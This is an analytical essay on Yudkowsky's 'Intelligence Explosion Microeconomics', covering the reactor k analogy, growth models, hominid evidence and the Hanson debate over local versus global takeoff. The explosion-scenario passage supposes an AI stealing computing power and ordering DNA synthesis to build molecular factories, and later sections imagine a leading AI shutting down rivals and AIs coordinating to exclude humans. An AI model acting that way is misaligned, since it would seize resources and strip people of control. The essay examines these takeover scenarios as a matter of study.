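# Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and returns on cognitive reinvestment

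## What the report asks, and the reproduction factor k

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is a technical report about what happens when a mind works on improving itself. Such a mind puts problem-solving ability into this work and gets some back. Yudkowsky asks whether it gets back enough to keep going, and how fast the process would run if it did. He wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which released it in April 2013. He last revised it that September. The report is 93 pages long, and much of it reads more like an essay than like economics. In its release notice, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, MIRI described the report as an explanation of one open problem in its research programme, and the report does not offer a finished theory of AI growth.

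The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

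A smarter machine may well design a better one, but Good's "unquestionably" holds only if each step is big enough for the series to go far. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this condition the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He saw several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or might not go together with skill at design. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving forever, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began.

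Two years later Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered 26 commentaries on his article, called the proportionality thesis the key issue, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. In the parody, we train a superteacher who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Hardly anyone expects one. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, the conclusion must depend on the size of the returns and not on the form alone.

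Yudkowsky was also continuing an argument with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008 on whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". The 2013 report is its last chapter. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could form a rapidly improving set of tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that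 good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he also draws on this idea when he argues that many parties would share in a takeoff. Yudkowsky attributed much of the difference between Engelbart's team and the first human brains to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) treats returns on cognitive reinvestment as a quantity, the further cognitive ability that a system gains by using its present ability to get better algorithms, more hardware or faster thinking. An AI might reinvest by rewriting its own code, writing a successor, designing a better chip factory, or earning money and renting more servers.

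Cognitive reinvestment plausibly yields some return, but whether it yields enough to sustain growth is disputed. People still confuse these two questions. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, noted that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for feedback above some threshold of strength.

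Yudkowsky separates his question from a general speedup of the economy, which economists already knew how to model. In a 1998 paper, Hanson considered emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, and supposed that firms could freely turn computers into skilled workers by running them. In his model, the world economy then doubles roughly every few months. But the paper does not model an agent smarter than any existing human, or address whether such an agent could invent an even smarter one, which was Good's whole point. Yudkowsky cites a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg, which found plenty of models of technological acceleration but a "notable lack" of models of an intelligence explosion.

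Yudkowsky also declines to begin by defining intelligence. He gives the example of early scientists wondering why fire is hot. If someone asks what they mean by "fire", they should point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks rather than reply that fire is the release of phlogiston, because the phlogiston theory is part of their answer to why fire is hot. Yudkowsky does have a definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to hit narrow targets among a vast number of possibilities, in many different fields, without wasting computation. He offers it as part of his personal theory and suggests that it may be the wrong tool here, since it does not correspond closely to anything in the historical record.

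This matters because a definition can appear to settle the question. One proposal Yudkowsky criticises counts a program as self-improving only if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest possible description, increases. Under that definition, an isolated deterministic system provably improves itself no faster than the logarithm of time. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish whether a program could spend a week on its own code and then be able to design new molecular machinery. Chalmers had avoided defining intelligence in a different way. His argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with it.

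Yudkowsky then sets aside whether an AI would want to grow as fast as it could, whether governments or anyone else would monitor and stop it, and whether some unrelated disaster would come first. He wants to avoid a conversation in which people dismiss an explosion because regulators will prevent it, then dismiss the regulators because an explosion is impossible, without examining either claim. The fastest possible growth rate also matters for policy, because if it is slow, nobody has reason to build an AI that deliberately holds back. So he asks what a rational agent could achieve by trying its hardest against the obstacles of the present world, which include firewalls on home computers but no global AI police. He adds that high returns would be neither good nor bad news in themselves, since the outcome would depend on the AI's goals.

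### k in the first reactor

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to explain what "enough" means. A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons that may split other atoms. The reproduction factor k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in one cycle. By analogy, an AI's k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

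Chicago Pile-1 was a heap of uranium and graphite in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing cadmium rod out of it, six inches at a time. Each pull raised k, and the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. A chain reaction levels off like this when k is below one and a separate source keeps adding neutrons, which in the pile came from atoms that split spontaneously. Each neutron from outside the chain leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, or ten if k is 0.9 and a hundred if k is 0.99. A process with k below one can therefore multiply what is put into it, but it cannot keep going without that input.

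Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the trace would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later. That is fourteen doublings, a rise of around 16,000-fold according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

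Total k was 1.0006, but 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed because they came from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, k was 1.0006 × 0.994 = 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the delayed ones. Because its growth depended on the delayed neutrons, the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. Yudkowsky adds that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

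After n cycles the neutron count has grown by a factor of kⁿ, so a doubling takes ln 2 / ln k cycles. For k = 1.0006 that is about 1,155 cycles, whether or not the cycles have to wait for delayed neutrons. The two speeds differ only because of the generation time, the length of one cycle. A US Department of Energy training handbook, *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, provides an independent check. It gives 0.00005 seconds for a prompt cycle and 12.5 seconds for a delayed one. With 0.65% of neutrons delayed, the average cycle lasts 0.0813 seconds. So 1,155 cycles take about 94 seconds with the delayed neutrons and 0.06 seconds without them, which is close to Yudkowsky's figures, given that his are for a different reactor.

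A system whose k exceeds one on its fast cycles alone is prompt supercritical. For an AI, the fast cycles might be rewriting software or taking over more servers, while a slow cycle might be building a chip factory. If growth requires new factories, people have years to notice it. Toby Ord revisited generation time in a 2026 analysis.

With cycles of equal length, a constant k above one gives exponential growth. Growth is faster than exponential only if k rises or the cycles get shorter. Chalmers quotes an example of shortening cycles from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who later marked it obsolete. In the example, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are themselves programs on those computers, the next doubling takes one calendar year, then six months, then three. Each cycle still only doubles the speed, but without physical limits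 infinitely many cycles would fit into four years.

The value of k also means little without the length of the cycle. A k of 1.0006 every tenth of a second and a k of 2 every two minutes describe the same nuclear pile. An economy that grows 3% a year has a k of 1.03 if a cycle is a year, and a k of 2 if a cycle is about 23 years. Changing the cycle length changes k, but not whether k is above or below one.

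### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky sorts views about AI into three cases, each with an argument and a scenario. He warns that the cases are points on a spectrum that reduces several dimensions to one, and that in each case people could dispute whether the argument leads to the scenario.

In the "intelligence fizzle" scenario, k is below one. The argument, which comes from computer science, is that most interesting tasks take exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in performance, because the space of possible solutions is exponentially vast and searchers soon use up the easy ones. In this scenario, engineers can build an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but it accomplishes less than he did because he and others already made the easy discoveries. A million copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and human labour stays cheaper than AI.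 Chips stop improving, partly because the benefits of faster chips no longer cover the cost of new factories, and life goes on much as before for centuries.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is just above one. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson, and says that Hanson had not confirmed it. The argument is that world economic growth has been roughly exponential for many decades as intelligent people invented things and reinvested the proceeds, and that there is no reason to expect AIs to behave differently. On this view, any one AI is small compared with an economy of seven billion people, so its progress depends mostly on outside research. AIs gradually take over cognitive work, and growth speeds up smoothly, perhaps until the world economy doubles in a month to a year. The dislocation is severe, but people have some chance to react.

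In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, k is well above one and the cycles are fast. Yudkowsky starts his argument with human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in cognition did not require exponentially more natural selection. (He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and returns to it later.) Humans also made their compounding gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do both. In the scenario, the AI improves its software and buys or steals computing power, and by the time those gains run out it is clever enough to design proteins. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the products to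 build molecular factories and then faster processors. People call this a hard takeoff, or FOOM.

The combustion and explosion cases differ less in k than you might expect from their names. An economy that doubles every month would also be growing far faster than any in human history, largely because its cycles run faster. The main disagreement is about which slow steps remain in the loop, and whether one project can do without the rest of the world.

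Only the fizzle argument comes with a formula, so a reader can test it. It assumes that an AI that invests cognitive work w in itself gets a return of log(w). If the AI reinvests that return, it gets log(w + log(w)), and the process repeats. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and every later one also rounds to 6.915. Near that point, reinvesting an extra unit of return yields about a thousandth of a unit, so k is roughly 0.001, which is far too low for an explosion under this assumption.

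The formula treats w as a fixed amount of work that the AI spends once, but a working mind keeps working. Let W be all the work it has done so far, let its ability be log W, and let ability set the pace of further work, so that W grows at the rate log W. From W = 1,000, the first doubling of W takes about 137 units of time, the next 251 and the one after that 461, whereas in an exponential process each doubling would take the same time. Over these three doublings, ability rises from 6.9 to 9.0, a gain of 30%. It has no ceiling, since each further doubling of W adds another 0.69. (In terms of the returns parameter r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative effort doubles, r starts near 0.14 and falls.) Logarithmic returns therefore rule out an explosion, but they do not by themselves lead to the scenario in which smarter machines are hardly worth building. That depends on how long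 a unit of time is and what a 30% gain is worth, neither of which the formula specifies.

Early readers raised a more basic objection by asking what units cognitive work is measured in. The objection is fair, because the logarithm of a quantity changes with the unit, and adding log(w) to w makes sense only if returns and investments share one. If the same work is measured in a unit 500 times larger, so that w is 2, the first return is 0.693 and the terms climb to 1.146, a gain of 65%, with k just under a third. If the unit is so large that w is below one, the return is negative. Chalmers had noticed the same weakness in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. If that argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He concluded that the argument is interesting only for measures that agree reasonably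 well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

### How far the comparison goes

Yudkowsky says of the reactor that "no argument by analogy is intended"; he wanted a simple process to start from. Physicists can count neutrons, which are interchangeable, but nobody has a comparable way to count improvements to a mind. Fermi also understood uranium well enough to predict which pull of the control rod would take k past one, and Yudkowsky expects no such precision about AI. He hopes to judge roughly whether self-improving AIs could pass the threshold and whether they would pass it by a wide margin.

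Another difference is that uranium bricks do not push the cadmium rod back out, whereas a rational agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way round it, buys whatever resource is cheapest, and moves its effort to where returns are highest. Economists study agents of this kind, which explains the word "microeconomics" in the title. A bottleneck identified in advance may therefore limit growth less than it seems to, but searching for the best route does not guarantee faster growth, because every route may be poor.

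The most serious objection to k itself came up in the discussion of the forum post *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*. Returns probably vary with the kind of task and the level of ability. Systems well below human level, near it, and far above it may each face a different curve, and there is no apparent reason why one smooth function should cover them all. If so, self-improving AI has no single k, and the question of whether k exceeds one has no answer.

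I think the objection succeeds against a single constant and leaves a narrower question standing.

A reactor's k also varies, depending on the rod's position and the pile's temperature. The value that mattered in Chicago was the one for the pile's actual state. Chalmers limits his own thesis in a similar way. He requires it to hold for some class of systems that people can build, over enough steps (he suggests a hundred) to reach superintelligence, but not for all possible minds or indefinitely. For AI, the part of the curve to measure is therefore the one that begins at present systems, and a k above one at its start would not guarantee a k above one further along.

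## What history says about returns on cognitive effort

In 2013 no AI had improved itself enough for anyone to measure the returns, so Yudkowsky turned to history. He lists a dozen cases that relate effort to results, and they seem to conflict. When a fixed chess program gets exponentially more computing power, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises only linearly. The power of computer chips and Intel's spending on research and factories both grew exponentially, but the spending grew more slowly. The world's output of scientific papers doubles about every twenty-seven years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans are far more capable.

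Rather than treat the case that looks most like AI as the precedent, Yudkowsky argues that all these records are true at once, so they must describe different parts of one function with many variables. In chess, for example, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Better algorithms raised ratings a lot, while extra hardware added little, so a graph of chess ratings by year combines two different returns. Yudkowsky would rather model playing strength as a function of computing power and the time engineers have spent on the algorithms.

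Some of the conflict also comes from units. Equal steps on the Elo scale multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. The same chess results no longer look like a poor return when reported as odds, because each doubling of computing power multiplies the odds by a constant.

### Folding in

In most of these cases, the effort came from outside the system being improved. Chess programmers, for example, did not become smarter as their programs improved. "Folding in" means taking a curve that relates effort to results and asking what would happen if the results supplied the effort.

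Let W again be all the effort so far, and suppose that output is W to the power r, the returns parameter, so that output doubles r times when W doubles. If the output now becomes the effort, W grows at the rate Wʳ. Starting from W = 1, three values of r give three kinds of growth:

| r | W after time t | W at t = 1 | W at t = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| 1 | eᵗ | 2.7 | 6.7 |
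| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 |

Each doubling of W takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. At r = 0.5 that is 41% longer, and growth is quadratic. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. At r = 1.5 each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and W becomes infinite at t = 2. Since nothing physical can become infinite, the formula must fail before then, when growth reaches some limit that the formula leaves out. None of the three curves levels off.

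Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do. Suppose human researchers, who think at a constant speed, double computing speed every 18 months. If they ran on the chips they designed, as in his 1996 example, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings would take 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months. If the researchers sped up continuously, rather than only at the end of each doubling, the total would be 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

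The calculation implies even steeper growth than the r = 1.5 case, because it makes speed an exponential function of effort, so r keeps rising. It does this by assuming constant research effort, which Intel never had. If effort had doubled every three years while chips doubled every 18 months, r would be 2, still enough for an explosion. The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) attributes Moore's law not just to engineers but also to improving culture, machines and software. Yudkowsky mentions that nobody can design a chip with two billion transistors without a computer's help, so computers were already helping to design faster computers. If better tools meant that effective effort was also doubling every 18 months, r would be 1, and the 36-month explosion would become steady exponential growth.

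Another difficulty is that the speed of a single processor stopped following its old trend in 2004, so later chips would have run more simulated researchers rather than much faster ones. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on Moore's law, since he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips and thinks an AI would avoid waiting for new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later examined whether better algorithms alone could cause an intelligence explosion, with the amount of hardware held constant.

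### When the causes of a trend change

Yudkowsky once asked the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law. The line continued straight through the dates when a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times. Yudkowsky asked why the old pace would continue once such minds existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to design at the same rate as the designers got better. Yudkowsky notes that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his view since.

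Yudkowsky thinks the 18-month doubling time in Moore's Law reflects how fast human engineers work. He imagines researchers who think a million times faster than people and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He argues that it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to produce the next chip, even with slow laboratory equipment.

This is a version of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed stopped trying to moderate inflation in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters should model microfoundations, the underlying causes that stay the same when policy changes.

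Robin Hanson defends the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases without modelling the details of the present one. Experiments support it for everyday plans. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year than if they picture each trip to the shops. Hanson's cases are the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a faster mode of growth. From their statistics he expected another transition, probably within a century, after which the economy would take between a week and a month to double. His forecast departs from the present trend because every case in his set broke the trend before it.

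Hanson also distrusted Yudkowsky's concepts. He wrote in 2008 that it is "way too easy" to generate new theories and abstractions, and that people should test them on familiar matters before applying them to remote ones. Nobody had measured "optimization power" or the difficulty curve for chips, and someone free to choose the shape of an unmeasured curve can get almost any forecast from it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson said that his main abstractions came from the literature on economic growth. He didn't think a factor must be negligible because his models omitted it, since every model leaves out something important.

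Yudkowsky's best reply is that the outside view works when the new case resembles past cases about as closely as they resemble each other. This year's shopping is that similar to previous years' shopping, but minds that redesign themselves probably aren't that similar to anything in the past. People also disagree about which past cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true so far.

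Lucas's critique gives a good reason to expect the old rate to change, but it does not supply a new one. Lucas wanted economists to find the deep causes and estimate them, and Yudkowsky concedes that he has too little data for that. Yudkowsky claims only that forecasts will be too low if they leave out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Hanson offers numbers, but four transitions are weak evidence for a doubling time of a week to a month.

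### What hominid brains can show

Yudkowsky relies more on evidence from human evolution than on evidence from computer chips. Natural selection worked on hominid brains for millions of years without any basic change in its method, and it cannot plan ahead. He argues that if such a process kept producing good returns, minds that can understand and redesign themselves should do much better.

Yudkowsky starts with the fossil intervals behind his simplified argument for an explosion. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*, which doesn't look like sharply diminishing returns. But the names mark places in the fossil record, not equal steps in intelligence, so returns could have been falling all along if the earlier step was a much larger gain. Yudkowsky replies that tools, campfires, throat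 shapes and brain sizes all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. He adds that under diminishing returns other species should have been catching up with the leader, just as many species are poisonous and none has pulled far ahead of the rest. The intervals measure only time, so they can't by themselves bound either the fitness returns or the cognitive returns.

Brain size is better evidence about returns on cognitive effort. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking would bring little extra benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky compares this with the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can raise total spending on lighting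 because people get more light for their money. In his view, better algorithms increased the benefit of additional brain tissue relative to the energy it used.

This premise implies a minimum fitness return, because larger brains must have improved survival and reproduction at least enough to make up for the energy they used. It also implies some cognitive return, since tissue that contributed nothing to thinking would have added no fitness. It doesn't show how much doubling a brain's size increases intelligence. When Yudkowsky announced his report, he presented this reading as a new idea and warned against treating brain growth as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with size. The role of algorithms is also an inference. More easily obtained food would have had a similar effect, just as cheaper electricity can raise spending on light.

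Human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with a larger prefrontal cortex, so human intelligence may have come mostly from greater size, with little change in the algorithms. Yudkowsky answers that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if scaling up an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. That is plausible but not decisive, because large brains use a lot of energy and large heads make childbirth difficult, which could have slowed the increase in size. Yudkowsky attributes the similar anatomy to the short time available. A mutation that is useful only in the presence of another can't be selected for until the other is common, and a few hundred thousand generations allow few long sequences of such mutations. If size was the main cause, the lesson for AI would be that adding hardware to a suitable design may greatly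 increase its capability, not that returns are low.

The remaining premise comes from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N, the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, the probability is 6% and the time is 768 generations. In the same population, a mutation with an advantage of 0.01% would spread in one case out of 5,000 and take about 230,000 generations, most of the time since humans and chimpanzees separated. Mutations with much smaller advantages could therefore hardly have produced the human brain.

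So the formulas set only a low minimum for the fitness return per mutation. The advantage could have fallen tenfold, from 3% to 0.3%, and a successful mutation would still have spread in under 8,000 generations. More mutations would have died out, though a larger population would also have produced more of them. Cognitive returns could have fallen even further than fitness returns, because if hominids strongly preferred the cleverest mate available, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring. An AI working on protein folding doesn't get that kind of bonus for being slightly better.

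Selection pressure on intelligence probably also rose. Once hominids relied on intelligence, differences in it would have had more effect on who survived. The later period would then have contained more selection than the earlier one, and returns per unit of selection would have been lower than the fossil dates suggest. Yudkowsky accepts this but replies that so much selection, at fitness returns high enough for mutations to spread, must have produced a very large gap between humans and chimpanzees. He says this is consistent with roughly linear returns, and that the rising pressure alone may explain the slight acceleration in brain size.

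His concession could weaken his argument more than he allows. Suppose ability rose as the 1.2 power of time, while selection on intelligence strengthened steadily, so that cumulative selection rose as the square of time. Ability would then have risen only as the 0.6 power of cumulative selection, making r 0.6. These exponents are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### Language, culture and the target of selection

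Humans went to the Moon, but no single human brain could have done it. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and pass on what they learn. Much of the gap between what the two species have achieved may therefore come from crossing one threshold, the ability to accumulate knowledge, and an AI that learned from human writing would start past that threshold. In that case, the human record would give no reason to expect a similar gain from a further improvement in brains.

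Yudkowsky discusses this objection at length. He replies that culture needs brains that can use it, and that chimpanzees with a perfect way of sharing skills would probably never understand linear algebra. Humans may also be barely over the threshold for accumulating culture, since they cannot copy a complete skill from one head to another, as AIs might. But going from no accumulation to a little could still be worth more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky argues that humans have probably not passed every important threshold, because they cannot rewrite their own code or expand onto new hardware. He also admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. His reply leaves large future gains possible, but it means that nobody can infer their size from the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

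In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope makes a related point about machine learning. Evolution changed the genome only a little at a time, while each brain learned from scratch over a lifetime and what it had learned was then lost. Human capabilities were bound to jump once each generation could build on what the last had learned. AI developers do not train their systems this way, so Pope considers human evolution a very bad guide to AI progress.

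In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at these things, but there was little selection pressure for such changes. When these skills became more useful, humans improved at them abruptly. AI developers try to make their systems useful all along, so he expected them to find simple improvements early and progress to be smoother.

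Richard Ngo examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and was only partly convinced. He gave a 50% probability that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% probability that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. As an example of an oversight, he cited the long neglect of neural networks after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Ngo also described how culture could become useful suddenly even under steady selection. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of transmission lasts ten steps on average, and at 95% it lasts twenty. A small gain in memory or attention could therefore double how long a skill survives. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought simple changes probably existed, since humans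 did evolve, and that the real question was whether human engineers would miss them.

Christiano's objection weakens the inference from a sudden human rise to a sudden AI rise more than it weakens the claim that high returns exist. Whatever selection favored, a modest change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could learn nuclear physics, so small changes in design can bring large gains in ability. Developers who look for such changes may find weaker versions of them earlier, which would affect how abrupt AI's rise is more than how far it goes.

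### From evolution to engineering

The argument also needs a link between what is hard for evolution and what is hard for engineers. Yudkowsky expects every step to be easier for engineers, because they can imagine a whole design and work back from a goal. Evolution has rarely produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, since half a wheel is of little use. But even if every step is easier for engineers, the relative difficulty of the steps could differ. Engineers might need eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky says this would astonish him, because humans share most of their brain architecture with chimpanzees and evolution made the last part of the progress in a relatively short time.

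Human evolution may have included a very improbable step that we would overlook, because intelligent observers exist only where evolution succeeded. Yudkowsky draws on work by Hanson, and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which implies that such steps should appear spread out across a planet's history. The time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to plausibly contain one. The hominid evidence therefore avoids this bias, but programmers may still struggle to reproduce what natural selection did easily.

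If the whole argument holds and steady selection produced steady gains in intelligence, then r equals one, and linear returns, when reinvested, give only exponential growth. A hard takeoff needs either an r above one or a short doubling time. Yudkowsky predicts that a self-improving mind will either stall or break through, with few cases in between, but at r = 1 a weak mind grows by the same percentage per year as a strong one. The fossils offer little support for a higher r if rising selection pressure explains the acceleration in brain size.

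Yudkowsky's evidence for a short doubling time comes from engineering. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day, whereas a single mutation with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, or about 15,000 years at twenty years per generation. Faster cycles would make exponential growth fast in calendar time, provided that more intelligence produces proportionally more progress in designing minds. We can't estimate how much more progress it produces from hominid evolution, because no hominid worked on the design of its own brain.

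## One project pulling ahead, or many advancing together

If AI does begin to improve itself quickly, the growth could happen inside one project that leaves the others behind, or across a whole economy of AI systems that share their improvements. Yudkowsky calls these local and global takeoff, and the choice between them was central to his debate with Hanson. He lists the conditions that would make each one extreme:

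| Condition | Local takeoff | Global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Designs differ so much that one AI's improvements rarely work in another | AIs are similar enough to trade code and skills |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little | Selling an innovation pays better than hiding it |
| Projects | Few | Very many |
| A large AI | Remains one agent with one set of goals | Splits into parts with their own goals |
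| Source of progress | The AI's work on itself | The wider AI economy and published research |
| Laggards | A small gap becomes a huge one | Laggards catch up on cheap knowledge |

Extreme local takeoff ends in what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, one agent that no rival can challenge. In Yudkowsky's example, the nearest competitor is only seven days behind, but the leader gains so much in that time that it can shut the competitor down. In global takeoff, AIs trade innovations, much as Stephen King sells a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys other books with the money rather than keeping the only copy. The conditions can also combine in other ways. For example, a few secretive companies could all use nearly the same design.

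A global takeoff might still leave people out, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. In *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson expected existing law to protect humans, because the AIs would depend on it too. Yudkowsky expected the AIs to coordinate and exclude humans.

### When a lead lasts

Yudkowsky explains that the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, even though knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Hominids did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not cross into the chimpanzee gene pool.

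Yudkowsky's main argument for a local takeoff is that large enough returns would outweigh all the other conditions, with the possible exception of large minds inevitably splitting into quarrelling parts. He illustrates this with a simple trick, which he doesn't believe exists, that would produce superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds after someone found it. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find the trick in those same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it, because keeping it secret for that long would be worth more than any price.

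The example works because five seconds is too short for anyone to copy anything. More generally, suppose rivals can copy each improvement after a delay d, and the leader's output doubles every T. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(d/T). If the delay is seven days, the leader is ahead by about 1% if output doubles every year, 18% if it doubles every month, and a factor of 128 if it doubles every day. To become a singleton, the leader therefore has to grow a lot in the time rivals need to copy it. Rapid self-improvement alone is not sufficient, as *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* also points out.

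Whether a leader's percentage lead grows also depends on the returns parameter r. At r = 1, a rival that stays a fixed time behind also stays a fixed percentage behind. At r = 1.5, on the curve in the earlier table, a leader that is 0.1 units of time ahead has 21% more cumulative output than its rival at t = 1 and four times as much at t = 1.9.

In 2008, Yudkowsky gave an argument for expecting very fast growth. He wrote that an AI on two-gigahertz processors would probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them is narrow compared with all the possible durations. The AI would then take either less than a week or more than a century, and if it needed a century, some faster project would overtake it. He called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument. It is weak because it spreads probability over powers of ten without considering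 what the AI has to do. If progress requires training runs that take weeks or factories that take years, the time needed falls in the range he treats as unlikely.

### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

Hanson thinks of a mind as a large collection of specialised modules, so he sees no single place where one project could improve all of it. In a passage in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he doubts that "betterness" has a conceptual essence that someone could discover in one jump. He also suggested in 2008 that AIs might buy and sell "mind parts". A project with a better part could then earn money by selling it, and its rivals would improve too.

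In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson (2017) argues that machines could become far smarter than people, and a world full of them could grow far faster than ours, without any one project taking over. For a local takeoff, he says, a team with a tiny share of the world's resources must, within hours to months, become better than everyone else combined, including the other AI teams, at improving its AI or at stealing resources. Hanson describes two ways this might happen. The team might find a big innovation in the AI's design that leads quickly to others, or the AI might cross a threshold beyond which larger systems are disproportionately capable.

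Hanson considers this unlikely because progress is rarely "lumpy", or concentrated in a few large jumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many small things and occasionally a bigger one, and that citation counts show no lumpy progress in any academic field. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, adds that technologies rarely improve abilities broadly, and that one project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long. A reader replied that lumpy progress and broad improvement are probably correlated, since an AI that could improve itself would produce both. If so, the combination is less unlikely than it looks.

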